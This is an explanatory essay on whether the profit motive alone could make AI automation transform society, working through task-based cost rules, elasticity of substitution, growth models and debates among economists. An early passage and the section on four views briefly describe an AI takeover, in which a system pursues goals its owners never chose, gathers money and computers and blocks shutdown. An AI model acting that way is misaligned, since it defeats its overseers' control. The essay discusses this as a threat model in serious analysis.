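# Whether the profit motive alone can make AI automation transform society

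## What the claim says and what would make it true

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines. It has gone on for centuries. Combine harvesters took over threshing from farmhands, and software took over most of what typists and travel agents did. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to work that needs language and judgement, such as writing computer code, and a number of economists and AI researchers think it could change society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. They disagree about what would drive the change. One claim is that the profit motive, the wish of firms and investors to earn more than they spend, is enough. Its supporters expect firms to keep building and buying automation software (software that does a task they used to pay a person to do) because it saves them money, and they expect these purchases together to remake the economy and society.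 Many other accounts depend on an AI system that acts on its own goals or escapes human control.

An insurer might replace its claims department with software that settles claims by the insurer's rules. Its managers want to spend less on wages, and the vendor wants the fee. Rival insurers would follow to avoid having to charge higher premiums. Nobody involved intends to transform society, but if the same happens in accounting, law, freight and medicine, the way most people earn a living will have changed.

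Suppose instead that a company builds an AI system to manage its investments, and the system comes to pursue a goal the owners never chose. It gathers money and computers to achieve that goal and blocks attempts to shut it down. This is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over decisions against the will of the people responsible for them. The insurer's software might be just as goal-directed, planning and acting over many steps to bring about an outcome, but the insurer's goals still determine what happens.

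### A claim about causes

The claim is true if profit-seeking would bring about a transformation without help from any other force. Other forces can still contribute. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a survey of the dispute for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that some American policymakers want to speed up AI to stay ahead of China. This national security motive can push in the same direction as profit without counting against the claim. Evidence that profit-seeking stalls on its own would count against it, for example if investors stop funding AI or the savings from automation stay small.

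The claim also does not imply that the result would be good for people. The mechanised loom was profitable and central to the Industrial Revolution, but Tawil notes that wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply once it spread. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises simulations that Korinek ran with the economist Donghyun Suh. In the scenarios where AI becomes able to do all human work within 5 or 20 years, output grows more than tenfold over two decades and wages collapse. Someone could want governments to stop the process precisely because they believe the profit claim.

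### How large a change counts

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI, for Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is AI that brings on "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed test which AI can pass in any of three ways:

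- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over 50 percent of the world's wages.
- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

None of these requires a machine that matches people at everything. The wage test is closest to the profit claim because it considers cost as well as ability. Software that does a lawyer's job at a hundred times a lawyer's fee does not pass. But the test covers only what AI could do, and capable software may go unused. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an expert survey from 2019, counts AI as transformative only when it changes society by actually replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. A collection of narrow systems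 could meet that definition.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the single label too coarse. They start with practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources, and then grade it by how broad and how extreme the change is. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

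Transformative change in Karnofsky's sense is the radical level, which is a very high bar. Muehlhauser warns in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone caution that there is no clear evidence that a single technology has ever produced radical change by itself, which matters for any claim that one cause is sufficient. They say that clusters of technologies have done so, perhaps together with other social forces, but that AI may already be a cluster, since language processing, computer vision and robotics are different technologies with a common method.

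Economic growth gives two yardsticks, one of which is the American record. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist blog, 2026) recounts that electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. So a technology can be as important as electricity without changing the long-run growth rate.

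The other yardstick is explosive growth, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles in under three years. That is far above 2 percent, but Davidson points out that growth has risen tenfold before. It first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. Forecasts for AI cover nearly the whole range between the two yardsticks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models scenarios that run from an extra 0.12 percent a year to 30 percent a year.

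Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would be strong evidence of transformative change, but the profit claim could be true without it. Korinek estimates that living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Over two centuries or more, that is an average of less than 2 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that even a very large increase in world output from AI could take so long that growth is never explosive. A tenfold rise over 20 years requires growth of about 12 percent a year, while the same rise over a century requires only 2.3 percent.

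### The task model

Economists who study automation mostly use a task model, which treats production as many tasks, each done by workers or machines. Its one rule is that a firm automates a task when a machine costs less per unit of the task than a worker does.

A claims handler who earns 30 dollars an hour and settles 10 cases an hour costs the insurer 3 dollars per case. If software settles a case for 1 dollar, the insurer automates, and its bill for 1,000 cases a day falls from 3,000 dollars to 1,000. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the same rule as ψk/r ≥ ψℓ/w, where each ψ is the amount of the task that one unit of capital (k) or labour (ℓ) can do, r is the price of the capital and w is the wage. Both sides measure work per dollar, which in this example is one case for the software and a third of a case for the handler.

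Skill alone therefore doesn't determine who gets the work. Suppose the software settled 20 cases an hour, twice the handler's pace, but needed computers that cost 100 dollars an hour to run. A case would then cost 5 dollars and the handler would keep the job. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) states the general result that people can stay employed even when AI is more productive at every task, because the choice depends on relative price. Conversely, if handlers' pay fell below 10 dollars an hour, they would undercut software that costs 1 dollar a case, and a cost-minimising insurer would hire them back. Jones and Tonetti rule out such "de-automation" by assumption, which is reasonable for their decades of historical data but less obviously safe for a future in which wages collapse.

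The machine's cost has to include everything it takes to get a usable result. Tawil reports the worry that a model may be right 99 percent of the time and still need a person to check all of its work. If the handler takes four minutes to check a case, that adds 2 dollars in wages, and the software is no longer cheaper.

The cheapest arrangement is often to automate some of the work and leave the rest to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that firms stop short of full automation once the next improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the labour it would save, because each improvement costs more than the last. Say the software can settle 800 of the 1,000 cases and people handle the hard 200, at 600 dollars a day in wages. Software able to settle those 200 would cost 200 dollars a day to run, so the insurer will pay at most 400 dollars a day for the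 improvement and will keep some handlers if it costs more.

When software gets cheaper gradually, the savings come after the switch. The insurer switches when a case costs 3 dollars either way, so it saves nothing that day. It starts saving as the price falls from 3 dollars towards 1. Jones and Tonetti conclude that automation helps mainly by moving a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve rapidly. They estimate that, at the task level, the productivity of American capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour.

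### From one task to the economy

Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. Suppose insurance consists of two tasks, deciding claims and inspecting damaged cars, and the elasticity between them is 0.5. The standard formula is then 1/Y = 1/A + 1/B, where Y is output and A and B are the amounts of the two tasks. One unit of each gives half a unit of output. Ten times as many decisions raise output only to 0.91, and infinitely many raise it only to 1, because the cars still have to be inspected. Every task is essential in this way when the elasticity is below 1, but the ceiling disappears when it is above 1. At an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in one task alone multiplies output about thirtyfold.

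The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. The shop then employs fewer people and produces more per worker, and if the kiosks save it money, it spends a smaller share of its income on wages. Pay doesn't have to fall when the labour share does. If the labour share dropped from 60 percent to 30 percent while output tripled, total wages would be 50 percent higher.

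Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates how much AI will raise TFP from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average cost saving on them. If tasks like claims handling made up 3 percent of the economy's costs and software cut those costs by two-thirds, TFP would get a one-time rise of 2 percent, about the same as an ordinary year of American economic growth. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth at least three to five times.

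### Five conditions

For the profit motive to be enough, five things have to be true together.

- Building the software pays. Developers and their investors must expect sales to cover the cost of research, chips and data centres, and must go on expecting it until the software can do a large part of all paid work.
- Using the software pays. The cost rule has to favour the machine, with checking and reorganisation included, in one task after another across the economy.
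- The gains add up to transformative change. This need not mean that machines do everything. *Explosive growth from AI automation* includes an argument for explosive growth with people still in critical roles, but with a warning that it is less robust than the other arguments there.
- The process still finds money and buyers as wages fall. Work is the main source of income for most people, so a firm that cuts its wage bill also cuts what somebody can spend.
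- The outcome does not turn on the AI's own goals. Firms might build a dangerous system purely for profit, but if it then took over, profit would have started the change and the machine's goals would have decided how it ended.

Without buyers or savings, society would change less. The last condition is different because if it fails and there is a takeover, society could change completely, but the profit claim would still be wrong about the cause.

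Four views of the claim differ over which of the five conditions hold. People who think market incentives lead to full automation accept all five and regard the result as close to inevitable. Those who expect bottlenecks and slow adoption to limit the change mostly grant that AI can be profitable to build and use. They deny that the gains will add up to a transformation, at least for some decades, because essential tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. They see little problem in finding buyers with money, since people will still earn wages for essential work.

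Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, also accept the five conditions. They disagree with anyone who thinks the outcome is good.

The remaining view is that the AI's own goals would decide the outcome. People who hold it can agree that profit pays for the software, but they reject the last condition, and their view doesn't depend on the condition about gains adding up. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

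## The view that market incentives lead to full automation

People who hold this view expect firms to replace human labour in virtually every job, because competition will reward the firms that do. The most direct case for it is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that there is no real choice between AI tools that help workers and AI agents that take over entire jobs, because agents are so much more useful that somebody will build them whatever anyone else decides. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. In their view, physical constraints determine what people can invent and in which order, and economic incentives determine what they then build. The founders have an interest in being believed, since the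 essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at their company.

### Whether the path of technology is fixed

Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that several people often make the same invention at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They add that, judging by the revenue of the chip-maker Nvidia, enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

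If this is the normal pattern, one inventor's refusal matters little. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, Héroult would still have made it cheap, and if one laboratory declined to build automation software, another would probably take its place. The examples support this, but they are all inventions that somebody made, so they can't show how many feasible inventions nobody made. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) offers some counterexamples. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago thinks the belief that technology's course is fixed in advance is just as much a matter of faith, and that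 it excuses people from responsibility for what they build.

The other historical evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated and terraced fields, cities on a rectangular grid, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies at the same stage of development will reach it regardless of their culture.

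The wheel is an awkward case for them. They list it among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, but Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys and never on carts, although the Maya had built a nearly straight paved causeway more than sixty miles long. Some historians argue that carts were not worth building without animals to pull them, which would fit the theory that incentives determine which technologies people adopt. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. If he is right, whole civilisations passed over a better method for centuries.

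Either way, the profit claim doesn't need history to be this uniform. A firm in a competitive market can't keep an inferior method for as long as an isolated society can. Aztec porters did not compete with Spanish carters before 1519, but an insurer competes every day with rivals who can copy a cheaper way of settling claims. So Drago's cases are strong evidence against the idea that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", but much weaker evidence against the idea that competing firms will adopt whatever is cheaper.

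Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The United States did nearly give up nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues say it was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning looks like a real exception, since the world has so far refrained from it. But cloning would take decades or centuries to produce any competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

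Drago calls this rule unfalsifiable, since any technology that people hold back will turn out not to have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair unless someone defines "decisive" beforehand. For automation software, it could mean a cost saving so large that firms without the software lose money at the market price. A bigger problem for a claim about the profit motive is that governments built nuclear weapons because they feared other governments, so the weapons show only that military rivalry can defeat restraint. The smuggled machinery is a closer parallel because it let industries develop abroad.

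Drago's best example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, so governments subsidised them and investors backed them until costs fell enough for them to compete. People changed the incentives, which then decided the outcome. It helped that electricity from a solar panel is as good as electricity from a coal plant. Barnett and colleagues grant that people can steer technology when a near substitute is available, so the dispute about AI is about whether tools that help workers are a near substitute for software that replaces them.

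### Why full substitutes might beat tools

Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to compare tools that help workers with machines that replace them. One way to improve cleaning is to give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish. The other is to build a robot that cleans a room by itself. Better equipment still requires a person in every room, so the supply of clean rooms depends on the supply of cleaners. With robots, a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. The essay extends this argument to virtually every job and concludes that tools are a stage that will last only while AI systems have limited abilities.

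But under the cost rule, a buyer will choose a well-equipped cleaner who cleans a room for 6 dollars over a robot that does it for 8, however many robots the factory can make. The example shows that robots can multiply without people, which is important for growth, but it doesn't show that anyone would want to buy them.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, argues that wages rise as an economy grows, while the cost of building a given robot need not. So if it is possible to build machines that can do all work, wages will eventually exceed the cost of those machines. Suppose a worker costs 50,000 dollars a year and a robot that can fully replace her costs 200,000 dollars a year. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the robot never improves, the robot becomes cheaper after 70 years. Better tools would bring that date forward if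 they made her wages rise faster.

This is a stronger argument for eventual automation than the history of the telephone, because it explains why firms would buy the machines as well as why somebody would invent them. But it doesn't establish when automation would happen, because that depends on the price of the machines. Firms would choose a robot over a worker after about 20 years if the robot cost 75,000 dollars, and after nearly 190 years if it cost 2 million. The argument also assumes that machines able to do all work are possible. Trammell and Korinek defend this assumption by arguing that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that had all of them could do every job a person can do, including jobs that nobody has thought of yet.

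### Whether people can change the direction

The economist Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, agrees that markets favour replacing workers over helping them, and thinks they favour it too much. Wages are the largest item in almost every company's budget, and replacing a person with a machine at one known task is easy to test and leaves the rest of the business unchanged. Engineers try to match human abilities because people have shown that the tasks can be done. American tax law also favours replacement. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains, and a business with no employees pays no payroll taxes. Firms also don't have to compensate for the harm that layoffs do to workers' families and towns.

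Workers can insist on a share of what they produce when a firm can't do without them. The political trap in his title is that they lose this power once machines take over their work, and with it the means to change the arrangement later.

So far Brynjolfsson's account supports the profit claim. Unlike the Mechanize founders, however, he thinks replacing workers is usually the less valuable use of a machine. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. Machines would have herded the sheep, made the pottery and bled the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and plenty of the goods they already made, but nothing close to modern living standards or health, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods. Similarly, he argues, robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, but Amazon changed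 how people find and buy books. He also reports that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

In Brynjolfsson's example, Daedalus's machines could only do the jobs that existed in ancient Greece. Barnett and colleagues have in mind machines that could also invent, and with those Greece would have moved beyond clay pots to new products. But Brynjolfsson's point holds until such machines exist, which may take a long time. Until then, the firm that gains most from AI could well be one that sells something new and still needs people to make it.

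Brynjolfsson writes that "the future is not preordained" and wants governments to tax wages no more heavily than capital and to support training. The cost rule limits what tax cuts can achieve. Suppose a worker costs an employer 60,000 dollars a year, of which 10,000 is tax, and a machine that does the job costs 55,000. Abolishing the tax would make the worker cheaper than the machine and save the job. If the price of the machine then fell to 30,000, the government would have to pay the employer at least 20,000 a year to keep the worker, and more each time the machine got cheaper. Trammell and Korinek conclude that permanently steering technology in labour's favour would probably be very inefficient and so very difficult.

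Drago puts more hope in the market. He expects people whose jobs are at risk to pay for AI that keeps them competitive, just as cheap fast food created customers for weight-loss drugs. Individuals are more numerous than companies and buy more quickly, so the makers of such tools might learn and cut costs faster, as solar panel makers did. He also thinks a small number of researchers could make a large difference by choosing what to work on, and notes that Meta reportedly offered one of them $1.5 billion. Drago has a stake in this view, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI for individual users.

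If he is right, the profit motive would both encourage and discourage full automation. But he acknowledges that his countermarket depends on ordinary people having money to spend, so it would shrink as automation spread, which is why he wants to start now. He also allows that people with tools may not stay cheaper than machines at every task forever. His argument is more about the next few decades than about the final outcome.

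Drago asks why a company that believes its cause is inevitable would need to recruit anyone. The founders of Mechanize can reply that they think only the outcome is inevitable, and that people can hasten or delay it. That is a large concession, because a delay of 50 years would determine whether most people now working ever lose their jobs to machines.

The essay also claims that full automation would be good for people, through cures for disease, longer lives and great wealth, which is a separate question from whether firms would automate. Water Above the Ocean's blog post *On technodeterminism, stability, and agency*, whose writer broadly shares the essay's determinism, objects that the essay gives no evidence or argument for this claim. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett himself guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years,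 and a two in three chance within 100.

Given these replies, the claim that the order of inventions is fixed looks wrong, or at least unproven, and the timing is uncertain. Still, no single developer can prevent automation by declining to work on it, competing firms tend to adopt the cheaper method, and full substitutes for human workers, if they are possible at all, will probably become cheaper than people at most work. But robots could replace every worker and cut their owners' costs by only a few percent. Full automation would transform society only if economic growth also sped up.

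### Why replacing labour could speed up growth

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but it can't add workers that way. As machines multiply, there are fewer workers per machine, so each new machine raises output by less than the one before. If a third of national income goes to the owners of machines, doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by about 26 percent in the standard model. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive.

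This limit disappears if machines can do all the tasks, including the building of more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output. Trammell and Korinek show that output can grow indefinitely in this case through the accumulation of machines alone, even if technology stands still. Once the human contribution has become negligible, the growth rate is

growth = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

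The saving rate is the share of output that goes into new machines, and depreciation is the share of existing machines that wears out each year. Suppose the saving rate is 25 percent, depreciation is 5 percent, and a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock. New machines then add 25 percent of one third, or 8.3 percent, to the capital stock each year. Subtracting depreciation leaves growth of about 3.3 percent a year. If a year's output is worth as much as the capital stock, growth is 25 percent minus 5 percent, or 20 percent a year.

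Full automation does not determine the growth rate by itself. Growth also depends on how long machines take to produce their own value in new output. If they take three years, a fully automated economy doubles every 21 years, slightly faster than the US economy has historically, whereas if they take one year, it doubles in less than four. In the three-year case, even an economy that saved everything would grow at only 28 percent a year, just short of the 30 percent that counts as explosive.

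Trammell and Korinek expect the ratio of output to capital to rise, because once labour no longer limits production, the best use of research money is to make machines more productive. If the ratio started at one third and rose by 2 percent a year, growth would climb from 3.3 percent to 20 percent in about 55 years. If the ratio rose by 10 percent a year, this would take between 11 and 12 years. Saving might also change as income moves from workers to owners, who currently save more.

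Growth could speed up if machines took over only the making of machines, while services such as haircuts still needed people. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, consumption then grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which machines multiply. If machines multiply by 20 percent a year and receive a third of the income in consumer industries, consumption grows by about 6 percent a year, and the labour share in those industries does not fall. Trammell and Korinek don't rely on this result, because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between machines and people in those industries. If the elasticity is lower, people remain the bottleneck for consumption.

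Trammell and Korinek think limited land, metals and energy would slow rapid growth but not prevent it for the foreseeable future. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth. If 5 percent of income goes to resources and the other 95 comes to go to machines, long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1 percent a year would then give growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when a third of income goes to machines, as it does now.

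The data do not yet show such a transformation. When Trammell and Korinek revised their review in 2025, they looked for warning signs and found that growth was not rising, capital and labour still substituted poorly for each other, and any increase in capital's share of income was modest and had other explanations.

### Automated research

Growth could also speed up if AI took over scientific research while production still needed people. Better technology would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more research machines, which would improve technology further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ ÷ T^β, where R is the amount of research, T is the level of technology, λ measures how much additional research helps, and β measures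 how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Whether growth explodes depends on the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times technology eventually doubles when the amount of research doubles. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about one third. At that value, doubling the research machines eventually raises technology by 26 percent. With 26 percent more output, the economy can buy 26 percent more machines, which raise technology by another 8 percent. The next round adds less than 3 percent, and the gains keep shrinking, for a total of about 41 percent. If the ratio were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and growth would explode.

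Other estimates of this ratio are higher. The average ability of researchers falls as more people go into research, but a company can run many copies of its best AI system. Correcting for this raises the ratio to about three fifths. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that it is above 1 for software. For semiconductors it may be as high as 5, if we generously assume that the industry did not benefit from advances elsewhere. These figures are for single industries, and an explosion in one industry might stall because it lacks something it needs from the others.

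Even a loop that dies out could produce a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips existing in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if the software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. The burst might also last long enough to produce the machines that automate everything else. Economic statistics would give little warning of it, so the lack of a clear change in the data so far neither supports nor refutes this version of the view.

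The profit motive could hold automated research back. A company profits from a better process only until somebody improves on it. If AI made improvements arrive ever faster, each would be profitable for a shorter time, and at some point firms would stop funding them. In several growth models, this effect alone prevents explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which automating part of the research process slows growth. Research may also need experiments that must be run in sequence, or data that only a larger economy can generate.

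These doubts matter less if machines take over production as well. In the model, growth then accelerates as long as λ/β is greater than the share of income going to natural resources. If that share is 5 percent, even the estimate of one third for λ/β is well above it. Trammell and Korinek think growth would accelerate for a substantial period before resources eventually constrained it more tightly.

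### Growth that follows computing power

Academic economists have reached conclusions similar to those of the Mechanize founders through different reasoning. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing power. He works out what happens under these assumptions in a competitive economy where firms choose between people and computers for each kind of work. Restrepo teaches at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

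He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. He proves that computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though the usual gains from specialising might suggest leaving some kinds to people alone. If people alone did some kinds, the output of those kinds would stand still while the rest grew with computing power, and this would hold back the economy. His result avoids the problem of essential tasks that improve slowly only because he assumes that computers can do every task.

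If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = A × (Q + C)

where Q is the economy's computing power, C is the computing power that it would take to do all the work that people do, and A is a constant. People and computers now add to each other, where before they multiplied. If they multiplied with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in computing power would raise output tenfold, and wages with it. When they add, the same increase raises output almost a hundredfold once Q is much larger than C, and leaves wages where they were. So output comes to grow at the same rate as computing power.

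Wages come to depend on the cost of replacing the worker. If doing an accountant's work for a year takes computing power worth 40,000 dollars, employers will not pay her more than that, and competition keeps them from paying less. She still earns 40,000 dollars when the economy is a thousand times larger. Labour's share of income is C ÷ (Q + C), where C is the computing power needed to do all the work people do and Q is the computing power available. The share is one half when computers can do as much work as people, 9 percent when they can do ten times as much, and approaches zero as computing power keeps growing.

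The chip figures given earlier suggest how far away this is. Going from enough computing power for 10 million people to enough for 8 billion is an 800-fold increase, which would take about eight years at one doubling every ten months. This uses a low estimate of the human brain's computing power. The highest estimate Restrepo cites is a thousand times larger and would add about another eight years. Both periods assume that the growth in chips continues and that the software exists.

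Restrepo does not predict that every job will disappear. People may keep supplementary work because they do it too cheaply for computers to be worth using, and he thinks much of today's work could be of this kind. His model therefore supports the Mechanize founders on growth but not on the automation of virtually all jobs. He also does not predict that workers as a group will be poorer. They could always set up on their own and produce as they did before AGI, so the market has to pay them at least that much in total. Individual groups can still lose, especially when computers take over the last task that only they could do. The result for workers as a whole depends on computing power and labour being the only scarce resources. If land is scarce as well, workers setting up on their own would have to bid for it against the owners of the machines. Trammell and Korinek find that wages tend to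 zero when machines are perfect substitutes for people and natural resources are limited.

In Restrepo's model, when computers also do science, output grows faster than computing power but does not explode. At Bloom's ratio of one third, computing power that grew by 20 percent a year would give output growth of about 27 percent. Trammell and Korinek get an explosion in similar conditions because in their model a larger economy builds more machines, which make it larger still. The profit claim depends on investors continuing to build data centres. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so he leaves open whether they would find this worthwhile, especially as wages fall behind.

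None of these models gives the AI any goals. Trammell and Korinek treat machines as a quantity of capital, and Restrepo treats AGI as a way of turning computing power into work. People and firms make all the decisions, mostly by comparing costs and returns. Cost-cutting could therefore transform an economy even if the machines had no goals of their own, provided that they could do the work. But the growth rates would be the same if the machines had goals and kept working for their owners, so the models give no reason to think that real machines would lack goals or keep obeying.

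## The view that bottlenecks and slow adoption limit the change

The growth models in the previous section mostly describe machines that can do every task. Other economists and computer scientists expect the change to be slow because they think AI will leave some essential tasks to people for decades and firms will take a long time to reorganise around it.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, illustrates the first reason with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold. Better engines would not have saved it. Jones uses the term "weak link" for an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. A company that sells phones has to design, manufacture and market them and look after its customers, and failing at any one of these can waste most of the effort put into the others.

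Single jobs contain weak links too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job involves more than reading scans. If software does three quarters of a job, the person who does the last quarter can become more valuable. Jones expects wages to fall where AI can do the whole job, as with Uber drivers.

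### How much one unlimited task can add

Suppose output Y comes from two kinds of work, software in amount X and everything else in amount Z. If the elasticity of substitution between them is σ, the standard formula is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + b·Z^((σ−1)/σ)

where a and b are constants that reflect the importance of each kind of work. In a competitive economy, the software term makes up a fraction s of the sum, where s is the share of income that software earns. The other term makes up the remaining 1 − s.

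Now let software become unlimited while everything else stays the same. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so the software term shrinks to zero as X grows, and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Output has the same negative exponent, so a smaller sum means more output. Solving for Y gives

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Jones and Tonetti, who derive this result, put software at about 2 percent of American GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. A more ambitious case is unlimited cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. The table uses an assumed income share of 40 percent for such work.

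| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software (2 percent of income) | Unlimited cognitive work (40 percent of income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent more output | 24 percent more output |
| 0.5 | 2 percent more | 67 percent more |
| 0.75 | 6 percent more | 4.6 times as much |
| 0.9 | 20 percent more | 99 times as much |

Each of these gains would happen only once. A gain of 67 percent would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth if it arrived over ten years, and about 1 point a year if it arrived over fifty. Growth would then return to whatever rate the remaining tasks allowed.

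The formula also allows for very large changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited amounts of the work that earns 95 percent of income would multiply output by 20. Korinek estimates that living standards have risen by about that much since the Industrial Revolution. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same change would multiply output by only 3.6.

### Why the elasticity matters so much

The elasticity determines how quickly people run out of valuable uses for something as it gets cheaper. If it is 0.9, the share of income that goes to software falls slowly as its price drops, so further improvements keep adding to output for a long time. If it is 0.3, the share falls steeply early on, and after that even a very large improvement affects only a tiny part of the economy.

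Computers provide some evidence for this view. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below 1 predicts such a fall.

But the fall is small given how cheap computing became. If the price of computing dropped a thousandfold over those 25 years, a fall from 4.3 to 3.0 percent would by itself imply an elasticity of about 0.95, and the table shows how much difference that makes. Jones and Tonetti can reply that computers also took over new tasks during those years, which kept the computer share from falling further. That is reasonable, but it means the computer data support an elasticity below 1 without showing how far below.

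Jones and Tonetti base their preferred elasticity between tasks, 0.3, on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of these studies finds an average of 0.3, while two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because the estimates also include the effect of firms moving tasks from workers to machines. Jones seems to have become more pessimistic since then. The Conversable Economist blog reports a calculation from his published article in which GDP rises by 19 percent when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up 50 percent of inputs. That result corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

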